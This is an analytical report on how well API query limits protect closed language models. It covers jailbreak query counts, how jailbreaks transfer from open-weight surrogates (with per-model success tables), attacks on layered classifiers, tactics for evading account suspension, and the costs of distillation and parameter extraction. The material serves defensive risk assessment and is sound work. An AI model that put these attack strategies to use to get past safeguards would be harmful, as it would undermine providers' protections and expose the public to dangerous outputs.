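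Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of their testers' prompts against several versions of the system. With the model's own refusal training as the only defence, 14% of prompts succeeded. A classifier on requests reduced this to 2%, and adding one on answers reduced it to 0.5%. At a 0.5% chance per try, an attacker would need 200 queries on average to get one answer. That rate reflects prompts from motivated testers, some of whom had watered down the original questions, so it is only a rough guide.

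If the simple formula held, about 540 tries on each of ten questions, or 5,400 queries in total, would give an even chance of answering all ten. The red-teaming results suggest that this estimate is much too low. Testers answered the easiest question in over 30 reports but the hardest in only four, and the hardest steps of a plan largely determine how long the search takes. By a stricter standard, which required answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, even the best tester answered just six of the ten questions across all their reports.

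Published query counts probably also understate how many queries a novice needs to get usable help with a difficult subject. Researchers stop a search when their judge recognises a good answer, and Anthropic told its testers which of their answers had passed, but a novice often can't tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Jailbreaks also tend to make models less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues ran two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

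An attacker has to search for a universal jailbreak only once, and each new question then takes perhaps one or two queries. Someone who wants 50 answers and searches separately for each, at 200 queries apiece, would use 10,000 queries, which is still far below the totals in Anthropic's tests. Someone who wants thousands of answers, or plans to sell access to the method, has much more reason to run the long search for a universal jailbreak.

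A query count for the model alone also can't be used as the count for the complete service, because an attack that defeats one layer may not defeat the others. After a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that getting past the model's refusals doesn't disable its separate safeguards, and that some of the published outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek.

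### Which searches a query limit can stop

A programmer can easily send 20 queries in a morning, so a provider can't set a query limit low enough to prevent a 20-query search without driving customers away. Price doesn't prevent the search either, since the 8.5 queries that a success took on GPT-5 would cost about 25 cents at Fernhill's three cents per query.

Fernhill's limit of 1,000 queries therefore offers little protection if its model is no more robust than those He and colleagues tested. An attacker who allows up to 20 queries for each of 50 requests would get about 42 answers at GPT-5's success rate, using only about 360 queries. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate, they would get 23 answers using about 710 queries. Only better refusals or classifiers would help much, because the search ends before it reaches the limit.

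Query limits do more against attackers who rely on repetition. Allowing 100 queries per request instead of 10,000 would have reduced Best-of-N's success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 78% to 41%. Still, more than half of the eventual successes came within the first 100 queries. A limit blocks only the requests that take many queries to jailbreak, which may also be the most dangerous ones if the provider has concentrated its safeguards on dangerous requests.

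The long search for a universal jailbreak is the search a provider is most likely to stop, but a daily cap alone won't stop it. Fernhill's attacker has 20 accounts, each limited to 500 queries a day, and can send 198,000 queries in about 20 days. If Fernhill suspends each account after roughly 50 queries, the same search takes almost 4,000 accounts. Anthropic gave its testers access, so their results don't reflect the need for extra accounts.

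Query limits therefore work only if the other safeguards make a search long enough to interrupt. They also protect only against attackers who have to search for a jailbreak themselves. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, or prepares one on an open-weight model, the next attacker may need only one query.

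## Allowing for attacks prepared on open-weight models

An attacker who searches for jailbreaks on an open-weight surrogate might make 10,000 attempts on their own hardware, keep the 50 prompts that worked and send each one to the closed model once. Only those 50 queries count towards the query budget. At Fernhill they would cost $1.50. At ten flags per account, the attacker would lose only five of their 20 accounts even if the classifiers flagged every query. Only the model's refusals and the classifiers can still stop these prompts.

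A prompt that works on the surrogate may fail on the target. The share that succeeds is the transfer rate, and researchers calculate it in different ways. Some send the target only the prompts that worked on the surrogate. Others send every prompt they prepared, which usually gives a lower rate. Few report how often the target answers the same requests without an attack, so it can be hard to tell how much the preparation contributed.

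### Transfer between image classifiers

Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a picture altered to fool one neural network would usually fool many others. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recounts that this held even when the networks had different architectures or were trained on entirely separate datasets.

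Papernot and colleagues then used transfer to attack commercial services. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), they showed that misleading inputs also carry over between quite different kinds of machine-learning models, and they attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016, formally published in 2017), they used a substitute model to attack a handwritten-digit classifier behind the API of a company called MetaMind. The classifier mislabeled 84.24% of the altered images.

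Other attacks did much worse. Ilyas and colleagues describe one that used several surrogates and did not query its target, the commercial image service Clarifai. Clarifai gave only 18% of the images the wrong label that the attacker had chosen. The goal was harder than in the MetaMind test, where any wrong label counted, and the surrogates had not been trained on Clarifai's answers.

There are three main explanations for transfer:

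- **Similar decision boundaries.** A decision boundary separates the inputs that get one label from those that get another. If two classifiers have nearly the same boundary, an input pushed just across one is probably across the other too. Tramèr and colleagues took this view in 2017 and worked out conditions on the data that lead to transfer in simple models.
- **Shared features.** Ilyas and others argued in 2019 that different models learn the same fragile patterns, which help them predict labels but which a small change to the image can disturb. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, summarise both this work and Tramèr's.
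- **Similar training data.** Networks that learn from similar data with similar goals end up treating inputs in similar ways, according to Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Since Szegedy's networks could differ in their datasets, the data apparently needs to be of the same kind but not identical.

These explanations are compatible, because similar data could lead two models to learn the same features and therefore have similar decision boundaries. They also give a reason to expect attacks to transfer between language models, which learn from much of the same public text.

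### Uneven results on language models

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that jailbreaks prepared on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, also worked on closed ones. The success rate depended heavily on the target. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) gives it as over 85% on GPT-3.5 but a little over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude-1.

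Later researchers had trouble getting consistent results. Meade and colleagues argued in 2024 that such attacks are not universal. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) cites their work as evidence that transfer is especially unreliable against models with heavy safety training.

In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested the attack by Zou and colleagues with small engineering changes. They prepared it on Llama 3 8B and tried it on 200 harmful questions. Averaged over three runs, it succeeded on 46.8% of questions with GPT-3.5, 5.8% with GPT-4 and 0.3% with Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model. The GPT-3.5 result varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.9 percentage points. Oddly, the attack did better on GPT-3.5 than on Llama 3 itself, where it succeeded on 31.5%.

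Yang and colleagues blame low transfer rates on unnecessary constraints in the attack, which confined the search to prompts that suited one model. Their own version raised the average transfer rate over seven target models from 18.4% to 50.3%, with 72.2% on GPT-3.5 and 13.5% on GPT-4. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that the attack was poor, so a provider can't assume that the next attack will transfer as badly.

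### Why image jailbreaks transfer poorly

Many language models also accept pictures, and an attacker can try to hide a jailbreak in one. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues and, separately, Rando and colleagues found that these image jailbreaks did not seem to transfer between models. This was surprising because text jailbreaks had transferred, and so had altered pictures aimed at image classifiers.

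Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation, which starts with two models that give identical outputs for every input but store information differently. Write the first model's output as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the model's internal representation of the input *x*, a list of *H* numbers, and *w* is a list of weights that turns those numbers into the output. The second model uses a rotated version of φ and adjusts *w* to compensate. An attack that changes *x* must affect both models equally, because they always give the same output for the same input. An attack that changes φ(x) directly has no such guarantee. If the rotation is random, the average size of its effect on the second model, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is about

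√(2 / (πH))

For a representation of 4,096 numbers, this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the defender as the attacker.

Developers have built many models that accept images by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image then acts more like a change to the model's internal representation than like ordinary input. In their experiments, which fit this view, text jailbreaks prepared on two such models succeeded on other models at rates from 0% to 100%, and tended to do better when the underlying language model was from the same family. Image jailbreaks transferred only between models with closely aligned representations.

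Transfer results on newer closed models are also weak. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an image attack prepared on a small open-weight model, Qwen2-VL 7B. On GPT-5, 26% of requests succeeded with the attack and 24% without it. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 20% and 30%. Without the baselines, the 26% and 20% success rates would have looked like evidence of substantial transfer. The paper suggests that Qwen2-VL 7B was too small, so an attack prepared on a larger model might do better.

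### What predicts whether a text jailbreak will transfer

Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict transfer. They gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model. They then measured two things:

- The strength of a jailbreak on a given model is the average score of its ten answers, where a higher score means more helpful and more harmful.
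- The similarity of two models depends on whether they group harmless prompts in the same way. For each of 10,000 such prompts, the researchers found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, then checked how far the two models' lists overlapped.

Strong jailbreaks were more likely to transfer, particularly between similar models. None of the highly similar pairs showed weak transfer, although jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models. This pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. High similarity is therefore a warning sign, but a target is not necessarily safe without it.

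Angell and colleagues also found that jailbreaks transfer more successfully when the surrogate has been trained on the target's answers to harmless questions, so distillation can raise the risk of jailbreaks.

Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 short jailbreak suffixes for each of four small models and studied the models' internal activity. Earlier research had identified a direction in this activity associated with refusal. The suffixes that transferred best moved the activity strongly away from that direction, and requests that barely triggered it without a suffix were easier to jailbreak. Similarity of meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

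Ball and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred more easily from a model with stronger safety training to one with weaker training than the other way round. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that the largest open-weight model tested was much less vulnerable to attacks prepared on smaller or different models, but it also reports high transfer rates from a single open-weight model to several leading closed ones. An assessor who tests only with a small, weakly protected surrogate may therefore underestimate the danger. The result will also date quickly because open-weight models keep improving.

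A surrogate's origin can also affect how well attacks transfer. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) pairs closed models that accept pictures with open-weight models expected to resemble them, some from the same developer. Attacks transferred better with these pairings than with random ones. A company that publishes an open-weight model related to its closed one may be giving attackers a better surrogate.

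Outsiders can't easily check how similar a closed model is to an open one, because the measure used by Angell and colleagues requires access to both models' internals. Comparing the models' answers is a poor alternative. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models, including GPT and Gemini models, and found that models that agreed on an answer often relied on different parts of the input. The provider has access to its own model's internals, so it can measure the similarity to popular open-weight models and should be willing to share the result with an assessor.

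### Transfer rates for recent closed models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the widest set of recent measurements in *JailBound*. They prepared jailbreaks on Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model, and sent them to dozens of other models without adapting them to each target. A test consisted of 169 prompts, each for a different combination of risk, subject and type of attack. They tried two versions of the attack, labelled A and B here.

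| Target model | Version A | Version B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.7% | 21.3% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9% | 29.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.5% | 40.3% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.4% | 46.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.2% | 56.8% | 47.5% |

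Wu and colleagues place the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the lowest range and the Gemini models in the middle. The most vulnerable open-weight model, OpenChat 3.6 8B, averaged 67.7%. But the groups overlap. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are nearly equal, and two small Llama models, at 24.0% and 26.1%, did better than any GPT model. With 169 prompts, chance could move a rate by six or seven percentage points in either direction. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is much too large to be due to chance, but most differences between models from the same company are too small to rank them.

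The cause of the differences between companies is unknown. Wu and colleagues mention provider filtering, model size and safety training as possible reasons, but their test can't separate their effects. Belonging to the surrogate's model family doesn't explain much either. Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in that family, averaged 41.9%, while models of similar size from Google and Mistral averaged about 44%.

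Version A succeeded on 64.5% of prompts against the surrogate, compared with 58.0% for version B, yet B transferred better to every target. This seems to conflict with Angell and colleagues' finding that strong jailbreaks transfer best, but they compared individual prompts from a fixed collection, whereas Wu and colleagues compared two ways of producing prompts. An attack tuned closely to one model may rely on quirks that other models don't share.

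Wu and colleagues do not report how often the closed models answered the prompts before tuning. The tuning clearly helped on open-weight models. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, success rose from 21.4% to 41.2%. The missing baseline for closed models makes it hard to judge the attack. It matters less for judging a query limit, because the attacker needed no search on the target, whether the tuning made the difference or the original prompt would have worked anyway.

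A successful attack in this test doesn't always produce a dangerous answer. The paper's examples of unsafe answers include responses to a request about tax planning and a request for satire about social status. Closed models probably resist more serious requests better. All nine models are also older than Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of target. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven attacks prepared on Qwen3 8B and sent to two closed models. The 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues succeeded on 2.0% of requests to OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the paper's own attack succeeded on 64.0% and 71.3%. These figures cover only prompts that had already worked on Qwen3 8B, so they should be higher than rates calculated from all prompts. Still, a provider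 that tested only the older attack would have wrongly concluded that transfer was no longer a problem.

Prepared attacks also needed fewer queries per success than direct searches, though the comparison is rough because the models, requests and judges differ. At an average success rate of 32.9%, prepared attacks need about three queries per success on GPT-5.1, while the best direct search needed 8.5 on GPT-5. For Claude Sonnet, the figures are about five for prepared attacks on version 4.5 and 31 for direct search on version 4.6. Direct searches eventually succeeded on more requests, and an attacker can combine the two methods.

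### Transfer against separate classifiers

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested transfer against a complete service that they built from open-weight models, with one classifier for requests and another for answers. They set it to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which gave the defence an unrealistic advantage. The strongest existing attack they tried failed on every one of a set of unambiguously harmful requests.

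Their new attack, which deals with the layers one at a time, succeeded on 71% of the same requests when the attacker could query the target and see which layer had blocked each attempt. When McKenzie and colleagues instead prepared the attack on a substitute service with different classifiers, it succeeded on 33% against the target. In both tests, a request counted as a success if any of 40 queries returned an answer with the maximum score for harmfulness.

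Losing access to the target during preparation therefore cut success by slightly more than half. It also cut preparation from 507 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip to 15, or from about $1,500 to $45 at an assumed $3 an hour. Either amount is well within the $30,000 budget of Fernhill's novice, though a novice would probably lack the skill to develop such an attack.

To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the attack behind the 33% figure by checking candidates against the target's individual classifiers, which an outsider usually couldn't do. They expect that an attacker could choose by testing on the whole service instead, but this would take more queries. The attack would also fail against a service whose classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it. The team found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their layers separately, but measured the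 transfer rate only on the service they built.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that providers give the same kind of refusal whichever layer blocks a request. Current services often reveal which layer it was, and the 71% attack depended on that information. Preventing transfer is harder. They advise providers not to release their classifiers, or closely related ones, as open-weight models or through a public moderation API. Training classifiers on private data or building them from an unpublished model also helps, because an attacker then has nothing similar to practise on.

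### Sending several prepared prompts

A low transfer rate protects a model only if the attacker sends very few prompts. Suppose each prepared prompt has a 5% chance of working, close to the rate Yang and colleagues found for the standard attack on GPT-4. If an attacker has 20 different prompts for the same request and their chances are independent, the repeated-tries formula gives

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

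Fernhill's attacker, who wants 50 answers, would get about 32. If they stopped after each success, they would need about 640 queries, which is within their budget of 1,000.

The true figure could be lower, because 20 prompts that exploit the same weakness may all fail together and, as with other repeated attempts, some requests may fail with every prompt. But the attacker can send the most promising prompts first. An assessor should therefore ask for the success rate after several different prepared attacks as well as after one.

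### Screening prompts on small models

Defenders can use transfer too. If jailbreaks for a large model often work on other models, a provider can first run each incoming prompt on a small, cheap model and check whether the output is harmful. Cai and colleagues published a design for this in May 2026.

The researchers first created 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large open-weight models and sent them to six small ones, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Many of the jailbreaks did not transfer reliably, but even a few unsafe answers were a useful warning, because harmless prompts almost never led a small model to produce anything unsafe.

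In the finished design, the small model writes 20 draft answers and a safety classifier checks them. If the classifier flags more than 15% of the drafts as unsafe (at least four of the 20), the service refuses the request without sending it to the large model. Otherwise, the large model answers as usual. The customer never sees the drafts, so their quality doesn't matter.

The design missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than the same classifier reading only the prompt. The reduction averaged 57% for the attack by Zou and colleagues but less than 8% for AutoDAN, which produces more natural text. Checking a prompt took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, whereas waiting for the large model's full answer before checking it took more than five minutes in the slowest case.

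The screen accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the classifier alone. That 2% false-positive rate is still high for a commercial service, and about 40 times the share of production queries that Anthropic's final classifier system refused. An attacker who knows about the screen also has a reason to look for prompts that work only on the large model. Cai and colleagues think this would be difficult because the two models divide text into tokens differently. Their tests used open-weight models as targets, so the benefit for a leading closed model is uncertain. The screen should be most useful against attacks that work on many models, which are also the attacks most likely to have been prepared on a surrogate.

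### How large a discount to apply

An assessor needs to decide how much of a query limit's apparent protection to ignore. Suppose tests show that the limit holds a direct search to a share *s* of harmful requests, and prepared attacks succeed on a share *t* with the first query. If the two kinds of success are unrelated, an attacker who uses both succeeds on

1 − (1 − t)(1 − s)

With *s* at 10% and *t* at 33%, the total is about 40%. It is 33% if transferred attacks also break every request that a direct search can break. In either case, 10% is far too low an estimate of how often attacks succeed under the query limit.

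The table below gives reasonable starting points based on the published results. For the closed text models, the ranges run roughly from the lowest to the highest rate for version B, since an attacker would choose the better version. A full discount means assuming that the query limit provides no protection.

| Target and attack | What to assume | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models, ordinary harmful requests | The first query succeeds on 20–30% | Full |
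| GPT models, ordinary harmful requests | The first query succeeds on 35–45% | Full |
| Gemini models, ordinary harmful requests | The first query succeeds on 45–55% | Full |
| Other closed models without their own test | The first query succeeds on at least 50% | Full |
| Subjects covered by strong separate classifiers | Each query has about a 1% chance | Partial |
| Jailbreaks hidden in pictures | No gain over sending the request without an attack | None for now |
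| Distillation and parameter extraction | The attacker still needs the target's own answers | None |

The full discount applies even to Claude models because a few more prompts would raise the success rate. If each prompt independently has a 25% chance of success, at least one of five would work on 76% of requests, and any practical query limit would allow five prompts.

The 1% figure for strong classifiers rests on two rough calculations. First, the test by McKenzie and colleagues found a success rate of 33% within 40 queries, which corresponds to about 1% per query if the tries are independent. Second, when Sharma and colleagues replayed their testers' prompts, adding classifiers reduced success from 14% to 0.5%. The same proportional reduction would take the average for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 20.8% to about 0.7%. An attacker with a prepared universal jailbreak could do much better, and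 none of these transfer studies measured that risk for a production system.

When each query has a 1% chance of success, account limits start to matter again. An attacker needs about 100 queries for each answer, and strong classifiers will flag many of the failures. If they flag 80% of all queries, each Fernhill account lasts for about 12 queries, and 20 accounts provide about 250, enough for two or three of the 50 answers the attacker wants.

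An assessor should assume a higher rate if the provider has published an open-weight relative of the model or its classifiers, or if someone has copied the model's answers on a large scale, as Anthropic says happened with Claude. An assessor should assume a lower rate only with evidence from recent attacks that were prepared on the strongest open-weight models available and tested against the complete service.

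## Estimating how many queries it takes to copy a model

Unlike a jailbreak search, distillation and extraction can't be done on a surrogate model. How much a query limit hinders them depends on how much each query yields. Researchers recovered most of a famous novel from one closed model with about 50 queries, but recovering a single layer of another could take up to 400 million.

### How a student learns from a teacher's answers

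After collecting the teacher's answers, the attacker discards refusals, mistakes and repetitive text and trains the student to reproduce what remains. The student processes each answer one token at a time. At every position it has the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens, and it gives a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual choice more likely. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

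loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where *pₜ* is the probability the student gave to the teacher's *t*-th token. A token with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The student therefore changes most at the points where the teacher wrote something the student would not have written.

In the original form of distillation, which Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens, so it also learned which other tokens were almost as likely. The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that closed APIs don't reveal enough for this, so most distillation today means training on text that a stronger model wrote.

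Hiding token scores does not prevent distillation if the provider still returns full solutions, because text alone is enough to train a copy. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of copying a Qwen3 model's maths ability. Training on the scores of only the most likely tokens recovered 12% of that ability. Training on the scores of all tokens recovered 56%, even though the student then matched the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly. Training on text that the teacher had generated recovered 96%. The scores came from the prompts alone, so they presumably contained little information about how the teacher works through a solution.

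### Reasoning traces and final answers

The final answer to a maths problem may be a single number, which gives the student model a few tokens to learn from and doesn't show how to solve the problem. A reasoning trace for the same problem can run to thousands of tokens, and the student model can reuse many of its steps on other problems.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained student models on the output of commercial frontier models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Students trained only on final answers scored 3%, while those also trained on the reasoning text scored 52% to 55%. Part of this gap may arise because students trained only on final answers stop writing out their working. But an attacker who collects only final answers still gets very little from each query.

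The difference is smaller where the answer itself shows the steps. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes student models that learned to do tasks on websites from a teacher's recorded actions. The students completed 41.5% of tasks when the recordings included the teacher's reasoning and 33.6% without it. Students trained with each passage of reasoning cut off after 500 characters did worse still, at 31.0%, perhaps because they learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

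Student models also learn more from complete traces than from shortened ones. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), a student with 9 billion parameters scored 86.6% after training on full traces and 83.4% on the better of two compressed versions. For a 20-billion-parameter student with a different teacher, the scores were 84.4% and 77.6%. Providers that return only summaries therefore reduce the gain per query but don't eliminate it.

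### From copied style to copied ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that early models trained to imitate closed ones mostly picked up their style and rarely their factual accuracy or abilities, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), an overview of the security of AI services. On that evidence, distillation was not much of a threat to the leading models.

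Reasoning traces changed these estimates in early 2025. The s1 model was trained on only about 1,000 examples, while DeepSeek used about 800,000 to distil its R1 model into several smaller ones. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) divides DeepSeek's set into roughly 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. It assumes an average of 750 tokens per example, or about 600 million tokens for the whole set. DeepSeek owned the teacher model and so had no query limit, but an outsider would have needed at least 800,000 queries to collect as many answers.

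These numbers differ so much partly because the two projects had different aims. A set of 1,000 examples can probably do little more than bring out abilities that a strong student model already has. DeepSeek wanted to improve a range of smaller models, and a quarter of its examples did not involve reasoning. An assessor estimating how many queries distillation takes should therefore specify both the skill being copied and the student model.

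### What additional queries add

*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) measures how much a student model gains from more examples. The experiment trained two small models on solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2 and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks. The last column of the table below divides the 72,400 additional examples by the number of percentage points gained.

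| Student | Accuracy with 16,500 examples | Accuracy with 88,900 examples | Additional examples per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 79.7% | 9,200 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 77.9% | 80.6% | 26,800 |

The student that started with less ability gained more. Both curves had almost flattened by the end, and the last two increases in training set size added less than one point in total. A newer teacher made little difference, raising DeepSeek-Math's score from 80.6% to 81.0%.

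A moderately strict limit would therefore give a provider little protection. Holding an attacker to 16,500 examples instead of 88,900 would cut their queries by 81% but lower the student's score by only three to eight points. To make a large difference, the limit would have to be well below the smallest set in the experiment.

Harder problems take many more examples. In *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), a Llama 3.1 8B student that had already trained on 400,000 examples needed about 482,000 more to reach 44.4% on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. It needed only 20,000 more when it wrote its own answers and the teacher scored them token by token, because training then focused on its own mistakes. That method requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, which a text-only API doesn't return. An attacker limited to the teacher's text output needs about 24 times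 as many additional examples.

Repeating prompts is much less useful than sending new ones. Libon and colleagues found that repeating prompts that had produced wrong answers helped greatly when a defence had distorted the answers, but made almost no difference otherwise. Once an attacker has a good answer to each prompt, the data budget limits them more than the query budget does.

The gain also depends on how well the teacher suits the student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that teachers with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters often produced weaker students than one with 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1 was a poor teacher for a student with only 3 billion parameters, and teachers from unfamiliar model families often did worse too. A provider therefore can't work out the value of a query from its model's strength alone, and an attacker will use some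 queries to find out what works.

### Narrow skills and broad ones

Copying a narrow skill can take very few queries. Many developers use a language model as a judge to score other models' answers for testing or training. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGESTEALER*, copied this ability from several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with roughly 300 to 2,000 queries. The best student models reached 73.3% accuracy in scoring single answers and 87.0% in choosing the better of two. At three cents per query, 2,000 queries would cost $60. Judging is a realistic target, since Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers in the same way.

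Broadly improving a leading model takes far more queries. Interconnects estimates that the exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens in the training stage where such data would be most useful. Interconnects considers the Moonshot and MiniMax data enough for a meaningful improvement but describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as "only scratching the surface".

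That dismissal seems to conflict with the experiments on small student models, whose performance leveled off before 88,900 examples. But those students were mainly learning to reason through problems and had much more to learn than DeepSeek's best model did. A few thousand well-chosen answers could still fill a specific gap in a strong model, so a small campaign isn't necessarily harmless.

However, more queries can't replace every part of training. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The attempts have to come from the model itself, so another company's answers can't substitute for them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes data distilled from other models as mostly a starting point and attributes the largest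 gains to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* argues that training on rivals' output mainly helps a company catch up with the leaders and gives it little chance of overtaking them.

If that is right, an attacker would pay less for answers than the full cost of developing a comparable model, because they would still have to pay for the reinforcement learning. Distillation can still be attractive. The Zyphra developer says his company and the Chinese laboratories use it because hiring human experts to write the same material is slower and far more expensive.

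### Recovering parameters

Parameter extraction is easiest with simple models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* credits Tramèr and colleagues with the first formal account of the problem in 2016. They extracted linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks with high accuracy, using only a moderate number of queries. A linear model with 100 inputs has only about 101 unknowns, and each precise score gives the attacker information about them. A large language model has billions of unknowns, and its answers depend on them through many layers of calculation.

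Attackers can copy a model more easily if most of it is already public. *From Models to Services* cites work that recovered the private final layer of a text classifier whose other layers came from a published model. A company that adapts an open-weight model and keeps only its own changes secret has less protection than one that trained the whole model itself.

The main result for production language models is still the 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues, which costs little money but takes a very large number of queries. The table below gives their figures for four OpenAI models. The hidden size is the length of the list of numbers that the final matrix turns into token scores.

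| Model | Finding the hidden size | Recovering the final matrix |
|---|---|---|
| ada | Under 2 million queries, $1 | Under 20 million queries, $4 |
| babbage | Under 4 million queries, $2 | Under 40 million queries, $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Under 40 million queries, $200 | Under 400 million queries, $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Under 40 million queries, $800 | Under 400 million queries, $8,000 (estimate) |

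The queries were cheap because OpenAI charged by the token and each query was very short. At a flat price of three cents per query, 40 million queries would have cost $1.2 million instead of $12.

OpenAI confirmed the hidden sizes, and the recovered matrices were nearly identical to the real ones apart from an unknown mathematical transformation. The corresponding matrix in Llama 3 70B has 8,192 × 128,256 entries, only about 1.5% of the model's 70 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the matrix, although it might help with other attacks.

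Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. A large enough collection of token scores reveals the hidden size, because the model computes each set of scores from a shorter list of numbers whose length is the hidden size. From nearly 6,000 sets of scores, which cost less than $1,000, they estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had a hidden size of about 4,096. Most known models with that hidden size have around 7 billion parameters, but gpt-3.5-turbo could have many more if it used only some of them for each token. Finlayson and colleagues did not think the hidden size alone would help a competitor build a better model.

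*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) calculates the cost of removing much of the uncertainty that the same researchers' 2024 attack left about the final layer. The queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters and prices like those of GPT-4 Turbo. This cost grows at least with the cube of the hidden size, so doubling the size makes the attack at least eight times as expensive. The calculation after the queries would be even harder. Finlayson and colleagues completed it for a model with 1 million parameters, but roughly extrapolated that it would take thousands of years on 64 processors for one with 70 billion.

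No published attack has recovered the full weights of a leading language model through its API. Methods that recover entire networks work only on small ones with a simple structure, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more than the final layer of a large model. In November 2026, *From Models to Services* still cited their work as its example of exact extraction from a production model.

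### The outputs that providers withdrew

Providers responded to parameter extraction mainly by changing what their APIs return or let users control. In 2023, OpenAI had already removed a combination of features that was useful for extraction because it gave customers log-probabilities for the tokens in their own prompts. OpenAI and Google made further changes after Carlini and colleagues privately reported their attack.

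The attack was about ten times cheaper when it used both log-probabilities and logit bias, a setting that adjusts the scores of chosen tokens, than when it used logit bias alone. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggested forbidding customers to use both in the same query. They also considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries for each prompt. But to stop attackers from dividing the work between accounts, the provider would have to pool records of all its users' queries, which could harm users' privacy.

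Hiding log-probabilities alone slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering one complete set of token scores from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo took 20,000 queries if the API returned the top five log-probabilities and 800,000 if it returned none. Removing logit bias as well would be effective, since they knew of no way to recover full scores without it. But some customers would lose a tool they use to block unwanted words or control the form of an answer.

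Most providers have accepted some loss of this kind. Finlayson and colleagues report that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. *Beyond Indistinguishability* notes that APIs that return probabilities typically do so only for the 20 most likely tokens.

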